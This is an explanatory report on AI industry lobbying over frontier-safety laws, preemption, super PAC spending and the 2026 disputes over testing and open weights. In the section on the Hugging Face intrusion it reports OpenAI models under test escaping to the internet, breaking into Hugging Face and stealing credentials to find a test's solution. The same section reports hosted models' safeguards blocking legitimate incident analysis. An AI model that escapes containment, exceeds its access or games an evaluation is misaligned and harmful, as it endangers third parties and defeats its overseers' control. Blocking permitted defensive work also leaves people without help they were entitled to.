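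New York followed California in part but kept its own 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. It also gave a new office in the state's financial regulator the power to write rules, a difference the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

One change helped open-weight developers without exempting them. When an unaffiliated outsider has modified a model, the developer's incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows. This helps because these developers often cannot see what others do with their models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the provision from the governor's approval memo.

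Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the signing and called the alignment with California a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". Its change of position suggests that it had opposed that version of the law rather than any law at all. Assembly Member Alex Bores, who sponsored RAISE, described a similar difference among companies and investors. He told Transformer that he had sent early drafts to the leading AI companies and that some groups replied with substantive comments. Others, particularly venture capital groups, offered no edits and later paid for a campaign to kill the bill. Bores is not a neutral witness, but his distinction is useful. A group that proposes wording, and softens its position once that wording is adopted, is more likely to want a workable law than one that engages only when the bill is about to pass.

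### Requests to delay the EU AI Act

In Europe the law was already in force, so the associations asked for more time. In June 2025, CCIA's European office called for a pause. In July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. They argued that companies could not prepare for the rules while the technical standards and guidance were unfinished. The complaint was reasonable, because the standards were late.

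The European Commission at first refused requests for a delay, but in November 2025 it proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months. It left in place the main duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August. Companies that use AI in sensitive decisions therefore gained more from the requests than frontier developers did.

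Individual developers had lobbied over the substance of the Act much earlier. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI urged EU officials in 2023 not to impose strict duties on foundation models unless someone adapted them for specific uses. Meta sought exemptions for open-source systems.

### Innovation and China

The associations warned that SB 1047 would push developers out of California and help countries that might not follow the same rules. How far this is true depends on what a law requires. If developers must prove that a model is safe before they train it, work may stop for months while foreign rivals not covered by the law continue. Publishing a framework and a report when a model comes out takes far less time. Anthropic wrote in support of SB 53 that it and many other frontier companies already followed the practices the bill would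 require.

Frontier AI development in California evidently continued under SB 53. In April 2026, about seven months after Newsom signed the law, San Francisco-based Anthropic gave selected users access to Mythos, a model that CSIS reports could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Continued development doesn't show that the warnings about SB 1047 were wrong, because SB 53 requires much less.

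Competition can also be a reason to have a law. Anthropic argued that without SB 53, developers would face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure work to compete. A law with penalties can solve this free-riding problem among the companies it covers, but not among rivals it can't reach, so the China argument becomes stronger as the duties become more expensive.

### Small firms and open models

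In their letter against RAISE, the associations described New York's more than 2,000 AI startups as the kind of innovation the bill put at risk. But hardly any startup has spent $100 million on computing power for training, so the bill would have placed no duties on most of them. Among the few possible exceptions, Transformer names Safe Superintelligence, a well-funded developer without revenue that was thought to be training large models.

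The thresholds that became law are even narrower. In May 2026, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS found only three models above 10^26 operations, one from OpenAI and two from xAI. The true number was probably higher, since developers rarely publish how much computing power they use.

CalChamber made a better version of the argument, that startups build products on large developers' models and so lose if a law makes those developers withhold a model or charge more for it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that SB 1047 would deter small businesses from using open-source models to compete with larger firms. Both effects are plausible, but CalChamber's veto request gave no figure for what startups would lose.

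The associations also criticised the thresholds that spare small firms. In the same veto request, the coalition complained that SB 1047 would hurt startups and leave cheaper, more efficient models "unchecked". A year later, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet asked California to regulate based on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Large companies that wanted to burden smaller rivals might well ask lawmakers not to base thresholds on the developer's size. But so might anyone worried about a cheap and dangerous model, and Newsom's expert group had also advised against such thresholds. The request alone therefore doesn't show the associations' motive. Having made it, though, they cannot treat the protection of small developers as a decisive objection to a safety law.

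Their case is stronger for open-weight models. A duty to shut down every copy, or to monitor everything users do, would in effect ban the release of weights. CCIA compared the developer to an engine maker, who is not to blame if a mechanic alters the engine and it explodes. The comparison works for changes the maker could not have expected, but less well for retraining a model to remove its safeguards, which a developer can foresee and test for before releasing weights it cannot take back. SB 53 partly makes this distinction by covering only "foreseeable and material" risks.

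### Trade secrets and security

BSA warned that a published safety plan could become a "roadmap for bad actors". That risk is real for some details, such as an unfixed weakness or the exact way a company screens for dangerous requests, but much smaller for the general account that SB 53 requires. Anthropic pointed out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had already adopted approaches similar to its own published framework.

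SB 53 also lets developers remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. California's public records law doesn't apply to incident reports or to the risk summaries that developers send to the state.

CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet still objected to giving reasons for redactions. Without reasons, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a developer had redacted a trade secret or an embarrassing test result. The associations had a stronger argument when they asked how the state would protect the summaries that large developers must regularly send to California's emergency services office. These summaries describe catastrophic risks from models the developers use internally, and an office holding them from several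 companies would attract hackers and foreign intelligence services. Stronger security at that office would meet this concern without weakening any duty on developers.

### Rules for uses instead of models

The associations often say that governments should regulate what people do with AI rather than the technology itself. BSA pointed out that the same kind of model can help run critical infrastructure or suggest a recipe, and that these uses call for different precautions. The argument is sound for a harm such as biased hiring, because the employer decides how to use the system and can check the results.

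The argument for regulating uses of AI instead of its developers is weak for the disasters that frontier bills address. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon is already breaking the law and will not obey another rule about uses. The developer can test whether its model would help such a person and block that help before release. If a model escapes its developer's control, there may be no user to regulate.

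The associations have not always welcomed rules on uses either. Lobbyists for TechNet and BSA took part in the 2025 campaign against California's bill on bias tests for automated decisions, which concerned uses. The EU rules that the Commission agreed to postpone after industry asked for a delay also concerned uses. An association can support use-based regulation in general and still reasonably object to a particular bill, but lawmakers who hear the argument should ask which rules on uses the association would accept.

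### Voluntary frameworks

In 2024 the CalChamber coalition gave existing federal measures as a reason for California to hold back. It cited safety commitments that many of its members had made to the White House, and a presidential order that required developers of the riskiest models to notify the government and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

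The commitments remained, but Bores told Transformer that he wrote RAISE because companies had not lived up to the spirit of them. He said some had released models without publishing safety reports. CSIS cites a 2025 Future of Life Institute index, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. The other four may have tested without reporting it, but a lawmaker could not check from public documents whether voluntary action was enough.

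Instead of outside audits, BSA proposed that companies assess themselves using the voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. SB 53 ended up between self-assessment and detailed rules. Each large developer writes its own framework, and the state can fine developers that break their own rules. This gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but because the law leaves most of their content to the developers, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

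### Differing state laws

The associations' most consistent objection is that companies will face a "patchwork" of different rules in 50 states. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Complying with many different laws does cost money, but these totals include bills on every AI subject, so they are little help in estimating how many safety laws a frontier developer must follow.

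The laws on frontier safety are fairly similar. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that bills in California, New York and Michigan would all make major developers publish their safety and security protocols. CSIS found four duties in all nine of the state, European and voluntary frameworks it compared: write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. A developer can often handle the differences by following the strictest rule. For example, a company that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day limit, though it must still meet the shorter deadline that applies in emergencies. Illinois differs more because it requires outside evaluation, which adds work that California and New York leave optional.

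The patchwork argument also gave New York a reason to take its thresholds and definitions from California's law, which lowers the cost of complying with both. Doing so weakened New York's law in several respects, but states could just as well agree on strict rules.

### The campaign for federal preemption

The associations prefer to resolve differences between state laws through federal preemption. Congress could set a floor, which lets states keep stricter rules, or a ceiling, which stops states from going further than federal law and so gives companies a single set of rules.

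The first big attempt to override state AI laws came in 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing them for ten years without creating federal safety duties in their place. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. A coalition then asked Congress for a shorter override in *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter organised by the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity. The override would have suspended certain state laws while Congress worked on a lasting national framework.

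CCIA's chief economist also estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would come from extra tax revenue due to faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate covers the effect of removing state AI laws in general, and doesn't measure what a frontier developer pays to comply with SB 53 or RAISE.

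During 2026, supporters of preemption in Congress began to offer more federal safety regulation in return. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which combined federal safety duties with a broad override of state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft was stricter than the state laws in one respect, because an event could count as a critical safety incident even if it had caused no actual harm.

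BSA (2026) called the draft "a credible and substantive effort", and TechNet hoped it would advance work on national rules that avoid conflicting state laws. NetChoice objected to the draft's audit and data-sharing provisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The associations disagreed about how much regulation to accept in exchange for a single set of rules. Some safety advocates thought the states were giving up too much. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework on frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

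Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption and introduced the safety provisions in July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. It would bar states from adding new duties in those areas.

TechNet responded that America needs a federal framework for evaluating national security risks, and called the June draft "a constructive starting point". *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Lori Trahan, does not quote TechNet, BSA or CCIA among the supporters. Their absence is only weak evidence of their views, since politicians choose whom to quote and an association may still be consulting its members.

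| Proposal | Limit on state laws | Federal safety duties offered |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | No enforcement of AI laws for ten years | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Override of laws it considers burdensome | A "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, July 2026 | No new state duties on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting | Published frameworks, independent audits and incident reports |
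| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | Override of state AI laws | A duty to design against catastrophic risks, and a government power to block unsafe models |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | States may keep more protective laws | Revised duties, with the full text still to come |

BSA's *National AI Legislative Framework Sets Path for Action by Congress* (2026) welcomed the White House framework. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said the framework underlined the urgency of advancing US leadership in AI, and warned that an overly restrictive approach "not calibrated for risk" might face legal challenge. The Senate draft would have required much more of developers and let the government block unsafe models. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have, and companies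 could have challenged a blocking decision in court.

Meanwhile, CCIA continued to fight individual state bills. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, arguing that the bill might fragment regulation, but he signed it. In November, Trahan changed the FRONTIER Act's preemption from a ceiling to a floor, which would let states set stricter rules. The associations would then have to accept federal duties without a guarantee of the single rulebook they have asked for, though a floor might still reduce the differences between states if most of them decided that the federal rules were enough.

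## Do associations speak for their members?

When a trade association opposes a bill, lawmakers may assume that its members oppose it too. Some members disagree in public, but more often they say nothing. California's SB 53 is an example. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the organisations that took a formal position on the bill, and Anthropic, a supporter, is the only frontier developer among them. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took no formal position, although associations they belong to opposed the bill or asked for changes.

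### Where positions differed

| Company | Association | Company's position | Association's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | TechNet | Supported SB 53 | Opposed it unless amended |
| Google, Meta | CCIA, TechNet | No formal position on SB 53 | Opposed it unless amended |
| Microsoft | BSA | No formal position on SB 53 | Opposed it |
| OpenAI | BSA, TechNet | No formal position on SB 53, but asked California to follow federal and global rules | BSA opposed it; TechNet opposed it unless amended |
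| Meta | AI Alliance, CCIA, Tech:NYC | No known statement of its own on New York's RAISE Act | Opposed it before the governor's changes |
| Anthropic | ITI | Broke with ITI over chip exports | Urged lawmakers to drop three bills on chip exports |

Anthropic and TechNet disagreed about specific parts of SB 53. In its letter of support, Anthropic praised the bill's exemptions for smaller companies and its whistleblower protections. TechNet and its co-signers objected to those exemptions and thought existing whistleblower law was enough. This comparison assumes that Anthropic was still a TechNet member at the time. TechNet had announced Anthropic's membership before October 2024, judging by the order of its *Member Announcements*.

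Anthropic and TechNet were closer in their long-term aims. Anthropic wrote in its endorsement that it would rather have federal rules than a patchwork of state ones, but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington had agreed on them. The two differed more on what states should do in the meantime. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the 2025 attempts to override state AI laws, according to the Future of Life Institute, while TechNet wants a single national law.

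A company's silence on a bill is harder to interpret. OpenAI took no side on SB 53, but it wrote to Governor Newsom making much the same argument about differing state laws as the associations, so it was hardly relying on them to speak for it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also opposed SB 1047 themselves a year earlier. Perhaps they said less about SB 53 because opposing such a mild bill would have looked bad, or because it mattered less to them.

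The Future of Life Institute says Meta opposed RAISE "through" three affiliated groups. That wording implies the groups were acting for Meta. The public record shows only that Meta belonged to them and that they opposed the bill.

Companies sometimes endorse a proposal alongside their association. Senator Ted Cruz's AI framework and SANDBOX Act would let companies apply for exemptions from federal rules while they test AI products. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* includes Meta and Microsoft alongside TechNet, ITI and NetChoice. Amazon, Google and OpenAI, all TechNet members, are not on it. They may have disliked the proposal or thought TechNet's support was enough.

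### Delegation, compromise or inattention

One explanation for these gaps is that companies deliberately leave unpopular positions to their associations. A developer that advertises its concern for safety could lose customers, staff or political goodwill by fighting a safety bill, while an association has no consumer brand to protect. Axios (2024) reported that growing technology companies want groups like TechNet partly to fight off bills they don't like. But companies that openly oppose those bills could want the same help, so the report doesn't show that companies use associations to avoid taking unpopular positions themselves.

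Ordinary compromise could produce the same gaps. An association with dozens of members may send a letter that lists every member's main complaint, even if no single member has all of those complaints. But if TechNet required strict consensus, Anthropic could have blocked its position on SB 53 by objecting, so either Anthropic didn't object internally or TechNet can act without every member's agreement.

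Members may also argue against an association's position and lose, or not follow the debate. TechNet's members include the exercise app Strava and the ticket seller StubHub, which have little reason to study a bill on frontier models. Inattention is less plausible for the largest companies. The chief legal officers of Google and Amazon both sit on TechNet's executive council, although a council seat doesn't prove that either reviewed a particular letter.

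| Explanation | Evidence in the association's records | Evidence in the company's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Company staff helped to draft or approve the letter | It makes the same case to lawmakers in private but says nothing in public |
| Compromise | Drafts changed as members objected | It agrees with some parts of the letter and not others |
| Outvoted | A recorded vote or written objection | It states its own view or leaves |
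| Inattentive | No comments from the company | It has no settled view on the bill |

Associations rarely publish drafts or votes, so outsiders mostly have to rely on how companies act. Anthropic openly supported SB 53, so it is very unlikely to have delegated its position to an association. Google and Meta could plausibly have done so, but a simpler explanation is also possible: they agreed with the associations and saw no need to send a second letter. Lawmakers could learn more by asking each large member, at a public hearing, whether it supports its association's letter and which amendments would change its position. A company that had delegated its position would then have to defend or disown it.

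### How many lobbyists work on AI

More than a quarter of federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, according to *Generative Influence*, a report from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026). The report counted 3,570 out of 13,699, up from 1,332 in 2022.

To get this number, Tanglis and O'Grady searched lobbying disclosures filed with the House of Representatives for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. About 90% of the lobbyists they found had mentioned AI itself. One mention in a single quarter was enough to include someone for the whole year, even if that person spent most of it on taxes or health care. The search also missed people who described their work vaguely, such as by listing "energy infrastructure" when they were lobbying on data centres.

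Many of these lobbyists don't work for AI developers. Tanglis and O'Grady's list of clients includes Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association. Software and services companies accounted for 30% of the corporate total, although that category excludes Google and Meta.

Counting each AI lobbyist once per client gives a 2025 total of 6,110. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of that total, and unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients made up the rest. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. ITI and Google had 45 each.

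Large companies can appear in such a count several times. Google has its own lobbyists and also pays dues to associations that have theirs. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, also hired lobbyists. An official who hears from a company and three of its associations may therefore be hearing the same company's views four times, or hearing some views that the company doesn't share.

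Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI. Their data can't test this claim because the count doesn't separate lobbyists who want weaker rules from those who want stronger ones or a government contract. It also doesn't measure how much time they spent on AI or whether any lawmaker changed position. Proposed rules may have partly caused the surge, since companies hire lobbyists when Congress starts to consider regulation. The Senate's near-unanimous vote against the moratorium on state AI laws also came in 2025, the year with the highest count. The data are better evidence of access. More than four in five lobbyist–client relationships are on the corporate side, so congressional staff probably hear business arguments far more often than others.

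### Studies of industry influence

Researchers have used interviews and documents to study regulatory capture in AI more directly. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what capture would look like in the United States, which companies were influencing policy and how. The experts worried most that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that gave some goals too much weight.

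Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider at all, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information that policymakers need in 9. These counts show which channels well-informed people consider important, but not how often companies use each one or how well it works. Seventeen interviews are also too few to represent everyone who works on AI policy.

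*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested one of these concerns. US agencies usually invite public comments before they make a rule, and companies might gain control of the process by flooding officials with technical material. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared different kinds of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

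Companies included fewer citations in their public comments than every other kind of organisation. Trade associations and coalitions included about 1.7 times as many as individual companies, and universities 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign that companies use public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with information. They note that the industry has large advantages elsewhere, including in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

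The study also found that associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of the companies they represent and government documents at more than twice the rate, but research articles at about the same rate. Tran and colleagues interpret this as a division of labour, in which companies comment more informally and their associations make the legal case. This would mean that associations add to their members' comments instead of just repeating them. But the study compared types of source, not positions, so it can't show whether a company and its association wanted the same thing. The pattern could also arise because associations employ more regulatory lawyers.

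Even a comment that looks influential may change little. Tran and colleagues cite work by Love on 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a public comment, they made no related change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often discuss comments from well-resourced groups and then reject them, which helps the agencies defend their rules in court.

### Money in the 2026 elections

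Super PACs are US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided they don't coordinate their spending with candidates. They have donors instead of members, so no company gets a vote on their positions by paying dues. They also try to change who holds office, while trade associations mostly try to persuade current officeholders.

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025 with around $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). It advocates light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. Filings cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) show that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another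 $25 million. The network supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through American Mission.

Leading the Future also has a nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, which promotes policies instead of candidates. In November 2025 the network announced that Build American AI would spend $10 million on a campaign for a national AI law. Such nonprofits generally don't have to name their donors publicly, which makes it harder to tell whose views they represent.

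Its main rival, Public First, favours stronger safeguards. It also has an arm for each party: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Amodei gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not go to elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift that pays for a group's other work can free its remaining money for campaigns.

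Neither network speaks for the AI industry as a whole, and even their links to individual companies are easy to overstate. The Brockmans' donation was their own, not OpenAI's. Stan reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. They also spent money on state elections (Chenoweth 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). The table shows some of the main congressional contests, with figures from Stan and Sataua.

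| Contest | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), together with another super PAC | – | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District, House | About $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | About $860,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
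| Montana 1st District, House | About $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | – | Flint conceded |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

The largest fight was over Bores, a prominent supporter of AI regulation and a sponsor of the RAISE Act. Leading the Future helped defeat him, although its opponents spent nearly twice as much. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network did not replace Bores with an opponent of regulation.

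Both networks then became more cautious. Less than a week before the general election, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

A super PAC's overall success rate is almost meaningless because it includes safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network with a strategy similar to Leading the Future's. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. An early count in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost 9 of the 12 competitive races called by then. This count combines the two industries, and crypto groups spent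 far more, so it is weak evidence about the effect of AI money alone.

Most Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races lost, but the election went badly for Republicans in general. Democrats won control of Congress, and voter anger over data centres contributed to some of their victories, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). In South Carolina, the winning Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Voters there may have rejected data centres, the Republican Party or the super PAC's money without having a view on state safety laws.

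Super PAC money can also influence lawmakers without changing an election result. White argues that much of the crypto super PACs' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. A lawmaker might likewise drop an AI bill to avoid becoming the next target, and a count of wins and losses would not show it. The 2026 results probably reduced that fear, but Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, more than twice what it had spent against Bores.

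## Why did some companies ask for rules in 2026 while others resisted?

AI companies split over federal rules in the summer of 2026, partly according to what they sell. Some developers sell access to closed models, which customers use over the internet without receiving the weights, while others release open-weight models. Chipmakers and cloud companies supply both groups.

### How one rule affects different businesses

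Suppose the government had to test every highly capable model before release and could delay or block it. How much a delay hurt a developer of closed models would depend on whether its rivals also had to wait. If its new model would normally lead the market for 120 days before a rival overtook it, a 30-day review that applied only to that developer would cut the lead to 90 days. If the rival also had to wait 30 days, the lead would start a month later but still last 120 days. A developer can therefore accept a review that covers all its serious competitors, but it has good reason to fear an order that applies to it alone. It also has a reason to want tests for open-weight models, since an exempt model could overtake its own during the wait.

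Open-weight developers have more to lose from a failed test. They cannot recall a model after release, so a regulator might demand stronger evidence beforehand or refuse permission.

| Business | Examples | Possible gain from mandatory testing | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers of closed models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Predictable launches; tests for cheaper open-weight rivals | Time, and some control over releases |
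| Open-weight developers | Mistral, Reflection | Evidence of safety to show customers | The whole product, if it fails the test |
| Chipmakers | Nvidia, AMD | Little directly | Sales to developers that the rule delays or deters |
| Cloud companies | Microsoft, Amazon | More trust from business customers | Some of the models they could host |
| Small laboratories | Arcee AI | An advantage over larger rivals, if the rule exempts small ones | Customers who prefer tested models |

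Companies that use AI have a stake in the rules too. DoorDash plans to keep sensitive work with a US provider and move routine analysis to much cheaper Chinese open-weight models, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026).

### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. Leading developers cooperated with the White House partly to avoid "more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

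Others in the industry apparently resisted. President Trump had planned to sign a broad executive order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

Trump signed the narrower version on 2 June. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs officials to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. The order states that it does not create a mandatory licence.

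Ten days later the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic decided it could comply only by withdrawing both models from every customer.

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the directive gave no details of the security concern. The company understood the concern to be that people could bypass Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. This is Anthropic's account, and the government had not published its own. The models were offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

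OpenAI faced a milder intervention later in June. Under pressure from the administration, it limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 Sol model to about 20 partners that the government had approved.

### Calls for predictable rules

These interventions gave sellers of closed models a direct commercial reason to want formal rules. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that executives at frontier developers told Politico the improvised controls were more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. The Software and Information Industry Association, which represents leading AI companies, said there was "a real need for a formal process". Its policy head, Paul Lekas, said the industry was preparing a coordinated push for a framework, through an executive order or legislation.

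Lekas was asking for a predictable procedure, which either a lenient or a strict rule could provide. Anthropic asked for more in its June statement, arguing that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process grounded in technical facts. Some companies may have held back, since industry representatives told Politico they feared retaliation for lobbying too hard.

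The heads of three leading developers also published proposals, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a body that could limit access to dangerous ones. They differed over who should have the final say:

- Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with power to block a release from its first day.
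- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded body under federal oversight, like the one that polices US stockbrokers. Its reviews would start as voluntary and could become compulsory. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI follows the same broad model.
- OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a US-led international forum, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify both companies and countries.

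Axios noted that large developers already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification would require, while startups and open-source developers would find certification much harder. Certification could therefore raise rivals' costs even if all three men sincerely want safer models.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. It planted a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, did not identify the model responsible.

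On 21 July, OpenAI identified the intruder as a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been running an internal test of the models' hacking ability with their safeguards deliberately reduced, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models exploited an unknown flaw in software inside OpenAI to reach the internet, then attacked Hugging Face to look for the test's solution.

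When Hugging Face investigated the attack, its staff first tried to use closed commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which contained real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on their own machines. The analysis took hours rather than the days they would have expected, and no stolen credentials left the company's systems.

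After the incident, Hugging Face advised defenders to have ready a capable model they can run themselves, but said the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### The open-weight letter

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published a letter urging policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the original signatories. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, SpaceX and DoorDash, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

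The signatories argued that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They conceded that nobody can recall released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they thought defenders needed models as capable as those attackers use. They also defended distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and asked lawmakers to address its unlawful uses with targeted rules.

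Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the letter was a response to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that had nearly matched the best US models. Reports at the time suggested that some US officials wanted to ban American companies from using such models. The letter did not mention the Hugging Face intrusion.

Amodei replied in a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

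The request on chips put Anthropic directly at odds with Nvidia, which sells them.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

On the day of Amodei's reply, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that develops open tools for cyber defence and asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Its 37 founding members included Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, Palantir, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face. The Next Web's *A Chinese model saved Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were absent. Z.ai was not a member either, although Nvidia presented work done with Z.ai's model as proof that defenders need open AI.

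Alongside the alliance's lobbying, members are contributing software that makes an AI agent's behaviour easier to trace, verifies an agent's identity, or finds exploitable bugs, according to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. Membership has since grown to about 120 and now includes Amazon, but not the other four.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told CNBC that the debate in Washington was about Chinese theft of intellectual property, not openness, and that any action would target Chinese companies. If he is right, the letter and the alliance were partly opposing a general ban that few people in government wanted. But open-weight developers could still have reason to worry, because a rule written for Chinese models might also affect the American companies that host or build on them.

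### The unpublished testing framework

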